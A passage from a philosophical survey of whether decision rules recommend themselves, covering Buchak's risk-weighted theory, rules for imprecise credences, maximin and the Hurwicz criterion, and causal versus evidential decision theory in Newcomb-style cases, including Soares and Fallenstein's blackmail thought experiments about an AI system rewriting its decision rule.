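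Buchak distinguishes three ways of choosing over time. A naive chooser starts on whatever plan looks best now and ignores what she will want later. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and treats them as fixed. A resolute chooser selects a strategy and sticks to it. Buchak agrees that naive choosers can be irrational but defends the other two.

Her defence of sophisticated choice treats a person as a series of time-slices, each of which can decide only its own actions. On this view, no time-slice could have chosen the million with the bonus. The earlier and later Rhodas are like two players who each respond as well as possible to the other and still end up worse off than they could have been. The result is unfortunate, but neither has chosen irrationally.

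This does not answer Pettigrew's test, because in that test an agent can sometimes choose the better strategy at a single time. Rhoda may be able to tell a broker never to buy the bet, which lets her present self choose that strategy. If she does, nothing goes wrong in practice, but she has still ruled out the strategy she would follow by applying her own theory.

Resolute choice is more promising. A resolute Rhoda would decide in advance never to buy. If the price turned out to be 0.1, she would decline the bet, although buying it would then be worth 0.15 to her by her usual calculation. Buchak thinks this way of choosing suits people who see themselves as single agents acting over time and who choose mainly among whole strategies. Briggs does not dispute that resolute choosers avoid strategies that are certain to be worse.

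As with the investor, the defence works only because Rhoda stops applying her usual rule to the later choice. The resolute rule endorses what she then does, much as an updateless theory would. Someone who adopts the resolute rule accepts Pettigrew's conclusion about the original rule, at least for decisions an agent could have planned for.

The resolute rule also makes Rhoda's choices depend on when she started planning. Suppose another woman has the same credence and risk function, but first hears of the bet when its price is already 0.1. She buys it, while Rhoda must decline the same bet at the same price because she considered it earlier. Rhoda could avoid this difference by asking what both of them would have planned at the start of their lives, but that plan would have to cover every decision they might ever face.

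Such planning is hard. An expected utility maximiser can solve each possible decision separately, or work backwards from the last one, but *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) warns that a resolute chooser's calculations may become intractable even for medium-sized problems. With only twenty possible yes-or-no decisions, there are more than a million strategies to compare. The paper also considers arrangements that give the agent's later selves a say in the plan. Later selves may accept such a plan more readily, but it need not be the strategy that the agent's theory ranked highest at the outset, so the original conflict can return.

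Rhoda could instead change how she updates her credences. Pettigrew and colleagues point out that her later choices would match her earlier strategy if learning which decision she faces changed her credences in the right way. To decline the bet at a price of 0.1, she would need a credence of at most √0.1, or about 0.32, in an event she had given 0.5. Yet she does not regard the price as evidence about the event. They accept that changing how she updates is a possible solution, since several standard arguments for conditionalising assume expected utility theory, but they consider it a serious drawback. Resolute choice at least lets her keep credences that fit her evidence.

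However, it weakens one of the main reasons for adopting a risk-sensitive theory. Many people find Allais's preferences reasonable when they consider each pair of gambles on its own. A resolute chooser has to treat those gambles as parts of a larger strategy, so whether she should still have Allais's preferences depends on what else she might have to decide.

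## Rules for imprecise probabilities and for total ignorance

Risk-sensitive theories change how an agent uses her credences, but they still assume that each credence is a single number. But the evidence often doesn't favour any particular number. For example, someone who knows little about tennis may have no reason to set her credence that Paolini will win at 0.4 rather than 0.6. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, attributes the growing popularity of imprecise models to the difficulty of handling agnosticism with precise ones.

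Imprecise models commonly represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. Suppose her set consists of all the functions that give Paolini a probability of winning from 0.2 to 0.8. On an interpretation that Pettigrew describes, her credence is indeterminate, and a claim about it is definitely true only if it holds for every function in the set. She is definitely more than 10% confident that Paolini will win, but it is indeterminate whether she is more than 50% confident.

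### Four rules and one choice

Each function in the set gives an option its own expected utility, so an option may have a whole range of them. Four rules use these ranges differently:

- *Global Dominance* forbids an option if its highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some alternative.
- *Maximality* forbids an option if every function ranks the same alternative above it.
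- *E-admissibility* forbids an option if every function ranks some alternative above it, even if different functions favour different alternatives.
- *Γ-Maximin* forbids an option if some alternative has a higher lowest expected utility.

The rules disagree about the following choice, where credences that Paolini will win range from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Option | Paolini wins | Paolini loses | Expected utility | Permitted by |
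|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on Paolini | 10 | 0 | 2 to 8 | Global Dominance, Maximality, E-admissibility |
| Bet against Paolini | 0 | 10 | 2 to 8 | Global Dominance, Maximality, E-admissibility |
| A sure 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Global Dominance, Maximality, Γ-Maximin |
| Bet on Paolini and pay a fee of 1 | 9 | −1 | 1 to 7 | Global Dominance |
| A sure 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | None |

Whatever the credence, at least one of the first two bets has an expected utility of 5 or more, so E-admissibility forbids choosing the sure 4. Maximality permits it because neither bet is better than the sure 4 according to every credence function. Γ-Maximin requires it because each bet has an expected utility of only 2 according to some credence function. E-admissibility and Maximality always agree when there are only two options.

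These rules are well established, and *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares several of them. Their users disagree about what it means when a rule leaves several options unrejected. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) distinguishes two readings. On the first, the rule selects all the remaining options. On the second, it has rejected the others but cannot compare those that remain, so it does not positively endorse any of them.

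### Picking at random

Suppose again that an agent may buy a bet that pays 1 if Paolini wins, at a price equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Her credences that Paolini will win range from *p* to *q*. Every credence function in her set favours buying at prices below *p* and declining at prices above *q*. At prices between *p* and *q*, some favour buying and others favour declining, so E-admissibility and Maximality permit either choice.

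She could toss a fair coin whenever the price falls in this range. Alternatively, she could act on the midpoint credence, (*p* + *q*)/2, and buy only at prices below it. A short calculation compares the two strategies:

1. They differ only when the price is between *p* and *q*. Each leads her to buy at half of those prices on average, so each has a probability of (*q* − *p*)/2 of making her buy in this range.
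2. The coin makes her buy at prices spread over the whole range, so she pays *p* + (*q* − *p*)/2 on average. With the midpoint strategy she buys only in the cheaper half and pays *p* + (*q* − *p*)/4 on average.
3. The midpoint strategy therefore saves her (*q* − *p*)/4 per purchase in this range. Multiplying by the probability of a purchase gives an expected gain of (*q* − *p*)²/8.

For credences from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. The gain does not depend on Paolini's chance of winning, because both strategies are equally likely to leave the agent holding a bet. Every function in the set therefore prefers the midpoint strategy, as Pettigrew noted in his 2025 lecture. E-admissibility and Maximality forbid the agent from tossing the coin, even though they permit any choice she might make as a result of the toss.

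A strategy can fail in this way even if it isn't random. Suppose she declines at prices from 0.2 to 0.5 but buys at prices from 0.5 to 0.8. She is as likely to buy as with the midpoint strategy, but pays 0.3 more on average, so her expected payoff is 0.09 lower. E-admissibility and Maximality permit each of these choices on its own but forbid the strategy as a whole.

The best threshold is 0.2 for a credence of 0.2 and 0.8 for a credence of 0.8, so the midpoint is not best under every function. Both rules therefore let her use any single threshold in the range.

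### How the finding changed

In his 2023 draft, Pettigrew tested these rules on the same range of choices as Buchak's theory. Each choice has two options and two states, and every combination of utilities from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the agent's rule permits both options, she picks one using a tie-break unrelated to the choice, such as always taking the first option.

When her credences range from 0 to 1, simple integration gives the expected utility of using each rule, and the results are the same under every function in her set.

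| Rule | Expected utility of using it |
|---|---|
| Global Dominance | 0.567 |
| E-admissibility or Maximality | 0.583 |
| Γ-Maximin | 0.600 |
| Expected utility theory with the midpoint credence | 0.617 |

Pettigrew also found failures for many other sets. Global Dominance fails for credences from *p* to 1 whenever *p* is 0.25 or less, though for some narrower ranges the midpoint rule does not beat Global Dominance by Global Dominance's own standard. In a case with three options and credences from 0.3 to 0.6, the agent's expected result is better with E-admissibility than with Maximality, and better still with the midpoint rule, according to every function. Pettigrew concludes in the draft that, of all these rules, only the midpoint rule recommends itself.

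In their 2025 paper, Pettigrew and colleagues judge E-admissibility and Maximality less harshly than before, writing that popular rules for imprecise probabilities "never straightforwardly undermine themselves". These rules do forbid some strategies that pick only permitted options, often including picking among them at random.

The 2023 calculations are still correct, but they assessed each rule together with one particular way of breaking ties. The 2025 paper separately assesses each strategy that follows a rule. The midpoint strategy always picks an option that E-admissibility permits, because the midpoint is one of the functions in the set and ranks that option first. So the midpoint strategy, which beat E-admissibility in 2023, was itself a way of following E-admissibility. The same is true of Maximality and Global Dominance. All three rules are therefore weakly but not strongly self-undermining.

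Which verdict is fairer depends on what it means to use a rule. If it means picking at random from the options the rule permits, Pettigrew and colleagues agree that E-admissibility undermines itself. They add that it also does so if the agent doesn't know how she will pick and gives each permitted option a precise positive credence of being picked, because her uncertainty affects the calculation just as random picking would.

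They also prove a result about E-admissibility, which permits a strategy if some function in the agent's set ranks it highest. Suppose every function in the set treats the decision she will face as independent of the state of the world. Then, by the theorem about expected utility theory, E-admissibility permits exactly those strategies that follow expected utility theory with a single function from her set, except possibly at decisions with probability zero.

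Maximality also permits only these strategies, but under stronger assumptions. The agent must have precise credences about which decision she will face, and she must be certain not to face a tie, whatever her credences about the world. The bet at an unknown price meets both conditions. If her credences about future decisions are imprecise as well, Maximality may permit other strategies. Pettigrew and colleagues find it troubling that she might then have to give up her strategy just because she learned enough to make those credences precise.

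### Γ-Maximin

Γ-Maximin does worse because it usually permits only one option. It does pass the test for a bet on Paolini at an unknown price. Someone following the rule buys the bet if the price is below *p*. Since *p* is also the credence that gives every buying strategy its lowest value, no other threshold is better by the rule's standard.

But suppose that, with probability one half, she will be offered a bet *against* Paolini instead, again at an unknown price. If her credences range from 0.2 to 0.8, Γ-Maximin requires her to buy either bet only at prices below 0.2. According to every function, that strategy has an expected utility of 0.08, while buying either bet at prices below 0.5 has an expected utility of 0.125. Γ-Maximin therefore forbids her to choose in advance the strategy it requires her to follow when a bet is offered.

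The 2025 paper makes the same point with Daniel Ellsberg's urn, a standard example used to motivate imprecise rules. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent faces one of two decisions.

| | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First decision: option A | £10 | £0 | £0 | £3.33 |
| First decision: option B | £1 | £11 | £1 | £1.00 |
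| Second decision: option C | £11 | £1 | £11 | £4.33 |
| Second decision: option D | £0 | £10 | £10 | £6.67 |

Γ-Maximin requires A in the first decision and D in the second, which many people also choose. If the agent thinks the two decisions equally likely, then whatever the colour of the ball, this strategy has an expected payoff of £5, while picking B and C has an expected payoff of £6. Applied to the choice between strategies, Γ-Maximin therefore forbids the only one that follows it in both decisions. If the first decision had only a 10% chance of arising, however, picking A and D would have the highest minimum expected payoff, £6.33, and Γ-Maximin would pass the test.

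E-admissibility permits each of the four options, but it forbids the strategy of picking A and D if both decisions are possible. A maximises expected utility only if the probability of black is at most 7/30, and D only if it is at least 13/30, so no single probability function supports both. Someone who adopted E-admissibility to justify Ellsberg's preferences could defend each choice on its own, but could not plan to make both.

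### Settling on one credence in advance

The simplest way to follow E-admissibility without breaking its own rules is to choose one credence from the set beforehand and use it for every decision. This also answers Adam Elga's complaint about permissive rules. According to *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a forum summary of his argument, he finds it absurd that such rules let an agent who wants money turn down two bets that would together guarantee her $5. An agent who acted on one precise credence throughout would accept at least one of the bets.

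However, an agent who settles on 0.5 buys bets at the same prices as someone whose credence was already 0.5. Pettigrew says that the midpoint rule is unpopular among supporters of imprecise credences because it makes imprecise credences indistinguishable from precise ones in practice. Settling on 0.3 or 0.7 would have the same effect.

Pettigrew and colleagues reply that acting as if one had a precise credence is different from having one, because the agent's judgements about individual options are still imprecise. At a price of 0.4, she judges that neither buying nor declining is ruled out, and lowering the price to 0.39 would not change this. Someone with a precise credence of 0.5 would judge that she ought to buy at either price. The agent's behaviour can also differ slightly, because her plan need not cover decisions she was certain she would not face. If one of these came up after all,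 she could act on a different credence from her set.

This view is harder to distinguish from permissivism about precise credences, on which each person must have precise credences but the evidence often allows a range of them. On both views, one person may reasonably act on a probability of 0.3 and another with the same evidence on 0.7, and each should be consistent across the decisions she might face. Pettigrew thinks that using an imprecise rule resolutely amounts to a version of permissivism. The 2025 paper leaves the matter open. Pettigrew seems right about planned choices, and the remaining imprecision is mostly in how the agent describes her reasons.

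She might also ask why she should coordinate choices when she will face only one of them. In the case of the unknown price, coordination gets her as many bets for less money. Its value is less obvious in another example adapted from the 2025 paper. Suppose her set contains only the credences 0.4 and 0.6 that Paolini will win. She will face one of two equally likely choices. The first is between £10 for sure and £20 if Paolini loses, and the second is between £10 for sure and £20 if Paolini wins. Taking the sure money in both cases pays £10. Judged by the credence 0.6, she should take the sure money in the first case and bet in the second, for an expected payoff of £11. Judged by the credence 0.4, she should do the reverse, also for an expected payoff of £11.

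E-admissibility therefore forbids her to play safe in both cases. Yet the strategy that is best by one credence has an expected payoff of only £9 by the other. Maximality lets her play safe because no alternative is better by both credences. That seems more reasonable, since she has no grounds for preferring either bet. If her set of credences also contained 0.5, E-admissibility would let her play safe too.

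A defender of imprecise rules could instead say that the way an agent picks is imprecise, as if she tossed a coin of unknown bias. Pettigrew and colleagues represent this as a set of picking strategies. Extended to such sets in the most natural way, E-admissibility still forbids any set whose members do not all follow one probability function, because each function ranks its own strategy highest. Maximality can permit such a set, because the functions differ on which single strategy would be better. But it is unclear how anyone would pick in this way, and evidence about the coin's bias would make the picking precise again.

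Judging a rule by the best option it permits in each case does not help either, because by that measure the ideal rule would forbid nothing. Another suggestion is that an agent left with several options should consult an expert or gather more evidence. The authors reply that if she can do this, it should have been among her options from the start.

Pettigrew also suggests that these results might support an argument against having imprecise credences at all, since for any imprecise set there is a precise credence function that is preferable as a guide to action when judged by that set.

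### Maximin and the Hurwicz criterion

In the middle of the twentieth century, Abraham Wald, John Milnor, Leonard Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow studied rules for people too ignorant to assign any probabilities. Maximin is one of these rules. Maximax compares the best outcomes of the options instead of the worst, and the Hurwicz criterion combines the two by ranking options according to

λ × (best outcome) + (1 − λ) × (worst outcome),

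where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the agent's optimism. Setting λ to 0 gives Maximin and setting it to 1 gives Maximax.

Pettigrew asks whether these rules recommend themselves to someone who may face any of the same two-option choices, again with utilities from 0 to 1. She might face a choice in which both options have a utility of 0 in the state that obtains, so every theory has a worst case of 0. Maximin compares theories only by their worst cases, so it permits itself. In another choice, both options might have a utility of 1, so every theory has a best case of 1, and the Hurwicz criterion gives every theory a value of λ.

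Maximin would pass even if the theories had different worst cases. It makes the worst outcome of each decision as good as possible, so no other strategy can have a better worst outcome across all of them. The Hurwicz criterion is not guaranteed to pass. Suppose λ is ½ and the agent will either choose between a sure 4 and a gamble that yields 9 or 0, or else receive 10 without having a choice. If she gets the choice, she prefers the gamble, which has a value of 4.5. Beforehand, the strategy of gambling has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of 0, so its value is 5. Taking the sure 4 has the same best outcome but a worst of 4, so its value is 7, which means that the Hurwicz criterion strongly undermines itself in this case.

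Maximin's passing on Pettigrew's wide range of decisions is not very impressive, since by the same reasoning it permits every other theory too. Maximin also has the familiar flaw of permitting some *weakly dominated* options, meaning options for which some alternative is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. For example, it permits an option that yields 0 in one state and ½ in another, even when the alternative yields 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Pettigrew therefore considers a stricter rule, Maximin+, which forbids weakly dominated options as well as those that Maximin forbids.

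Maximin+ could fail its own test in two ways. Another theory might have a better worst case, but every theory has a worst case of 0. The remaining possibility is that another theory weakly dominates Maximin+. Pettigrew rules this out by contradiction:

1. Suppose some theory *T* is at least as good as Maximin+ for every combination of decision problem, state and tie-break, and better for at least one.
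2. Take a combination for which *T* is better. Keep its decision problem and tie-break fixed, and vary only the state.
3. The option that *T* picks in this problem is then at least as good as the one Maximin+ picks in both states, and better in at least one. It weakly dominates the option that Maximin+ picks.
4. But Maximin+ never permits a weakly dominated option, so there is no such theory.

The same change can be made to Maximax and the Hurwicz criterion, and on this range of decisions the stricter versions pass as well.

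On this range of decisions, Maximin+ still permits adopting any theory that never picks a weakly dominated option, including expected utility theory for someone who gives both states positive credence. Maximin+ requires the patient choosing between the two medicines to take medicine 1. But if she were choosing a theory before learning which of these decisions she would face, Maximin+ would let her adopt expected utility theory, which would have her take medicine 2.

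## Whether causal and evidential decision theory recommend themselves

The theorem that expected utility theory recommends itself does not cover Newcomb's problem, where the agent's choice is evidence about what box B contains. CDT and EDT both extend expected utility theory to such cases, and both sometimes recommend that their followers adopt a different theory.

### Where the proof breaks down

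The proof compares theories one decision problem at a time, which relies on two assumptions:

- Adopting a theory has the same bearing on the state of the world as picking the option that the theory picks.
- Adopting a theory has no bearing on which decision problem the agent will face.

Suppose a follower of CDT will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and the predictor will scan her tonight. Adopting a one-boxing theory now would cause the predictor to fill box B, but taking one box tomorrow would not. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, CDT values adopting a one-boxing theory at $990,000 and a two-boxing theory at $11,000, but it will still prescribe taking both boxes tomorrow.

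Buchak's theory at least recommends itself to an agent who is certain which decision she will face. CDT can fail even then.

EDT has no trouble with this case, because adopting a one-boxing theory and taking one box are equally good evidence that box B is full. It does have trouble when the boxes are transparent. An agent who sees a full box has different credences from one who sees an empty box, so she faces a different decision problem. The theory she adopts beforehand is strong evidence about which problem she will face.

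Pettigrew and colleagues extend the proof to decision problems that are evidence about the state. This extension does not help here, because the agent's own theory affects what she should expect. Pettigrew's 2023 results do not cover such cases, and he still listed them as a worry in his 2025 lecture.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) reaches a similar condition by comparing the expected utility of following each theory. If agents model their situation correctly, and a theory affects their utility only through the act it selects, then CDT does better than EDT, and a third theory, which the paper calls PDT, does best. A predictor who reads an agent's theory from her code seems to violate this condition, because the theory then affects what is in the box before the agent acts. The result therefore gives CDT no reason to recommend itself to someone about to meet such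 a predictor.

### How the verdict varies between worlds

Skyrms points out that a decision rule may recommend itself in some worlds, or sequences of decision problems, but not in others. This applies to both causal and evidential decision theory.

| What the agent expects to face | Does CDT recommend itself? | Does EDT recommend itself? |
|---|---|---|
| A choice of medicine | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem, before the scan | No | Yes |
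| Newcomb's problem, after the scan | Yes | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, before the scan | No | No |
| The two sodas, before drinking | Yes | No |

In Yudkowsky's case of the two sodas, a follower of EDT eats vanilla and takes the $1,000 only if she committed herself to eating vanilla before drinking the soda. A follower of CDT takes the $1,000 whether or not she committed herself.

Now suppose an agent will face either Newcomb's problem, with probability *q*, or the two sodas. She must adopt CDT or EDT today, before any scan or drink. EDT would earn her $979,000 more in Newcomb's problem, and CDT would earn her $1,000 more with the sodas. EDT is the better choice if

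*q* × 979,000 > (1 − *q*) × 1,000,

that is, if *q* is greater than 1/980. Both theories accept this calculation. At this early stage, adopting a theory is evidence only about things it can also cause, so CDT and EDT have nothing to disagree about. If Newcomb's problem is likely enough, a follower of CDT should become a follower of EDT, and if it is very unlikely, a follower of EDT should become a follower of CDT.

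With a wider choice of theories, causal and evidential decision theory would both recommend one on which the agent takes one box and eats vanilla. Functional decision theory (FDT) is meant to give these results, but a list of instructions written for these two problems would also give them, so the recommendation does not single out FDT as the correct theory.

### Transparent boxes

Meacham illustrates EDT's failure with the transparent boxes case. Once the agent sees what the boxes hold, her choice is no longer evidence about their contents, so EDT prescribes taking both boxes, whatever she sees.

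Before she looks, she can compare four policies. As before, the predictor is right 99% of the time and responds only to what the agent would do if she saw both boxes full.

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected payoff before the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take B only | $990,000 |
| Take B only | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take B only | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |

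EDT itself ranks the second policy highest, but its followers carry out the last.

In Meacham's own version, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will take only box B. He has to exclude agents who would take both boxes if box B were full and only box B if it were empty, because no forecast about them could be correct. For agents who would take only box B if it were full and both boxes if it were empty, either forecast would be correct, and Meacham supposes that the predictor then leaves box B empty. The best policy in his version is to take only box B whatever one sees. Someone who follows it will occasionally see that box B is empty, take it anyway, and leave $1,000 behind.

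A follower of EDT would also pay not to see the boxes. If she arranged before the forecast to wear a blindfold, she would later take only box B, and the predictor would probably fill it. The blindfold is worth up to $979,000 to her. Good's theorem about free evidence does not apply, because her access to the evidence affects the forecast. Schwarz likewise argues that the theorem, stated without restrictions, is false.

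*Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* reports that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class its author taught were following EDT. They argued that committing oneself to one-boxing makes it likely that the predictor will put a million dollars in the box. After some discussion, many of them agreed that this reasoning also supports taking one box when both boxes are transparent. The reasoning they found convincing was closer to an updateless theory than to EDT.

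### Satan's Apple

Meacham's example of CDT's failure has no predictor and comes from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, which are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the whole. He offers Eve the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he has offered her every piece within two minutes. Eating a piece gives her utility equal to its size. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which has a utility of −10.

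Eve believes that accepting any one piece has no effect on whether she accepts the others. Consider the first piece:

1. If she is going to accept infinitely many of the others, declining this one will not save her. Accepting it gains her 1/2.
2. If she is going to accept only finitely many of the others, accepting this one will not get her expelled. It again gains her 1/2.
3. Either way, she does better to accept.

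The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she accepts them all. Her total utility is 1 − 10 = −9, while declining everything would have given her 0. If she had accepted only the first 100 pieces, she would have stayed in Eden with a utility of 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰, almost the value of the whole apple. CDT therefore ranks the strategy its followers carry out far below accepting only the first 100 pieces.

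No strategy is best, since accepting 101 pieces is slightly better than accepting 100. Meacham deals with this by letting a theory permit any option whose value is close enough to the upper limit. Every strategy that gets Eve expelled falls far short of that limit.

EDT also fails if Eve treats her choices as evidentially independent. But if she takes accepting one piece as evidence that she will accept all the rest, EDT could recommend stopping.

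The example depends on there being no last piece. If Satan cut the apple into 100 pieces and Eve were expelled only for eating all of them, she would decline the last piece after eating the other 99. A causal decision theorist could therefore blame the infinite series rather than CDT.

However, *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not choose, and her predictions are 75% accurate. She cannot have predicted that the buyer would choose both, so at least one box contains $3. The buyer must therefore consider at least one of the boxes 50% or more likely to contain $3. By CDT's calculation, that box is worth at least $1.50, so he buys. But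 whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing $3, so his expected gain is (0.25 × $3) − $1 = −$0.25. Before the seller made her prediction, CDT would have recommended a policy of never buying, which costs nothing.

### What a follower of CDT would turn herself into

Soares and Fallenstein ask what an agent would become if she followed CDT and could give herself any decision rule. At time *t*, CDT recommends the policy π with the highest value of

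Σ Pₜ(*w* : adopting π at *t*) × u(*w*),

where the sum runs over possible worlds and Pₜ(*w* : adopting π at *t*) is her credence at *t* in what adopting π would cause. She should then act on this policy for good. Ordinary CDT instead makes a new calculation at each choice, using what she can still affect at that time. The new rule keeps the original standard, so she has no further reason to rewrite herself.

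As with the copied agent, the successor's behaviour depends on when the predictor scans the agent. If the scan comes after the change, the successor takes one box. If it comes before, the change cannot affect what is in the box, so the successor takes both.

Suppose two followers of CDT rewrite themselves, one on Monday and the other on Wednesday. A predictor scans both on Tuesday, and both choose on Friday. The first takes one box and can expect $990,000, while the second takes both and can expect $11,000. On Friday they may have the same desires and the same beliefs about the predictor, yet act differently because they rewrote themselves at different times.

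Even if the predictor foresaw on Tuesday that the second agent would rewrite herself on Wednesday, this makes no difference under CDT, because Wednesday's decision cannot cause Tuesday's forecast. The agent therefore has a motive to write an exception for earlier scans into her new rule, since by CDT's calculation the exception earns her an extra $1,000.

She can write it only if her successor will know when the scan took place. Otherwise, she must choose one policy for both cases. The arithmetic is the same as in the choice between CDT and EDT, so if the probability that the scan is still to come exceeds 1/980, she should become someone who always takes one box.

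### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use a case called Retro Blackmail to show how the exception can lose an agent money. A researcher has acquired the original source code of a wealthy AI system that follows CDT. He can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million. He is cautious and will release it only if he becomes confident that the system will pay. After he gets the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the system can rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay.

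If the system would take this chance to rewrite itself, the researcher could tell from the original code and would not release the virus. Yet CDT advises against rewriting. Let *x* be the system's credence that the researcher's model of it would decline to rewrite itself, leading him to release the virus. The system treats *x* as fixed because its own decision has no effect on the model. If the virus is released, rewriting increases the loss from $100 million to $150 million, so the system expects rewriting to cost it *x* × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if *x* is 1, the system would pay $49 million to prevent the change.

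It would not have helped for the system to rewrite itself earlier, because its original code existed before it first ran and nothing it does can cause that code to be different. The successor that CDT recommends also pays the researcher, as does an updateless variant of CDT.

A programmer who follows CDT can affect the researcher's prediction through her choice of code, so CDT recommends writing a system that refuses to pay. But when the system uses CDT to redesign itself, the theory recommends a design that pays.

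A causal decision theorist can reply that the programmer and the system control different things, so there is no contradiction. This is a reasonable defence of CDT as an account of rational choice. But designers still cannot build a system that follows CDT and rely on it to replace CDT with something they would prefer, which is the practical difficulty that led Soares and Fallenstein to construct the case. The programmer can accept this without giving up CDT, since CDT recommends that she build a different kind of system.

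### What a follower of EDT would turn herself into

Soares and Fallenstein briefly say that EDT is unstable for similar reasons, but it would replace itself with a different theory than CDT would. In Retro Blackmail, the system's decision to rewrite itself would be evidence that the researcher's model of it would do the same. EDT therefore recommends rewriting even though the researcher already has the code. Similarly, a follower of EDT who can change theories after Newcomb's predictor has scanned her still prefers a one-boxing theory.

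Another of their cases, Evidential Blackmail, is a problem for EDT. An AI system assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts perfectly whether the system would pay him $100 million if he sent it a certain message. He sends the message if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and the system would refuse. The message explains all of this and asks for the money.

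Once the message arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal. The system therefore expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so EDT recommends paying. The policies of paying and refusing compare very differently before any message arrives.

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Message comes, lose $100 million | No message, lose $150 million | $100.2 million |
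| Refuse | No message, lose nothing | Message comes, lose $150 million | $0.6 million |

Choosing a policy at this stage gives the system no evidence about the scandal. The choice affects only whether the researcher will send a message and how the system will respond. EDT therefore recommends adopting a theory that recommends refusing to pay. CDT recommends refusing at both times, because paying cannot prevent a scandal, so CDT recommends itself here.

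At time *t*, EDT recommends the policy π that maximizes Σ Pₜ(*w* given that the agent adopts π at *t*) × u(*w*). As with CDT's successor, the agent would keep acting on this policy whatever she learned later. If she changes to it before seeing two transparent boxes, she will leave the $1,000 behind. If she gets the chance only after seeing them, she has no reason to change. In this case EDT's successor depends on when the agent looked, whereas CDT's depends on the date of the scan.

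Factors other than new information also matter. Before drinking one of the two sodas, a follower of EDT would adopt a theory that prescribes vanilla, but afterwards she would not. She still does not know which soda she drank, but the desire it created may influence her choice of theory as well as her choice of ice cream, so adopting a theory that prescribes vanilla would be bad news about the million dollars.

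### The Binding Principle

An agent who can bind herself in time may avoid these losses without changing theories. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve's trouble comes from her inability to bind herself, not from her decision theory. Meacham calls the general claim the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory.

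The principle needs a restriction. Suppose a rule tells people to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimise it if they cannot. The absurd advice affects only people who cannot bind themselves, but it still counts against the rule. Meacham suggests applying the principle only to theories whose advice depends solely on the agent's current credences, utilities and options.

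Meacham represents binding as additional options. For each strategy, the agent has an act that leads straight to the result the strategy would have produced. As Schwarz puts it, binding effectively turns one's future self into an automaton. Meacham represents it this way because he thinks the three philosophers cannot mean the willpower to carry out one's plans. Someone with a strong will who always followed CDT would end up with the same result as any other follower of CDT, and if she carried out a plan that CDT forbade, she would no longer be following CDT.

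With these options, both theories pass Meacham's test in the cases where they had failed. Before she sees the boxes, a follower of EDT binds herself to taking only box B. Eve binds herself to accepting some large but finite number of pieces. The follower of EDT does as well as any strategy allows, and Eve does nearly as well. If the Binding Principle is correct, the failures of agents who lack these options do not matter, and both theories are self-recommending in the relevant sense.

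However, this is an odd kind of self-recommendation. The theory endorses what its follower does over her whole life only because she stops using it after binding herself. If she used it again when she saw the boxes, it would recommend taking both.

Binding also comes too late if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born. A follower of CDT would then never bind herself to one-boxing, because doing so could not cause the predictor to fill the box. CDT still recommends itself to her, but she can expect only about $11,000. Meacham concludes that the Binding Principle would not answer the argument from riches against CDT. It would protect EDT from the matching argument about transparent boxes, and from a case in which EDT's followers lose money betting on baseball.

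An EDT agent who knew from the beginning of her life what was in the transparent boxes would never bind herself to taking one box. This doesn't make the same trouble for EDT because, as Meacham points out, she would never have expected one-boxing to make her rich, so by her own credences she has missed nothing.

### Why Meacham rejects the principle

Meacham compares the Binding Principle with a similar defence of CDT in the case where a man trying to avoid Death must choose between Damascus and Aleppo. Some philosophers reply that he could toss a coin. If Death cannot predict the toss, the man has a 50% chance of survival and a stable decision. Under a Mixed Acts Principle, CDT's instability would then not count against it, because the instability arises only for people who cannot randomise.

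Meacham finds this implausible. A man with a coin that Death cannot predict is in a different and much better situation than a man without one, so a theory that advises the first man well can still be faulted for advising the second badly. Omniscience would also be useful, but we cannot ignore a theory's bad advice to people who lack it. Similarly, Eve would have been fine if she could bind herself, but that is not the situation she is in.

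He accepts the weaker principle that a theory is not at fault for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding. But this does not protect CDT or EDT, because other rules avoid these results without binding. Under his cohesive decision theory, agents should do what they would initially have wanted to bind themselves to do. An agent who follows it takes only box B when both boxes are transparent, without having made any commitment. It also permits Eve to stop after finitely many pieces but does not require her to stop at any particular one.

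A defender of the Binding Principle could say that an agent who cannot bind herself is not choosing between strategies. Her theory may rank its own strategy low, but she cannot act on that ranking. This seems right about Eve if she can only accept or decline pieces. The defense does not apply to an agent who can change her decision theory before a predictor scans her, because adopting another theory is one of her options.

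Cohesive decision theory can also meet the restriction on the Binding Principle, because Meacham gives a second version that depends only on the agent's current attitudes. It values a strategy at

Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σ icᵢ(*w* : strategy) × u(*w*),

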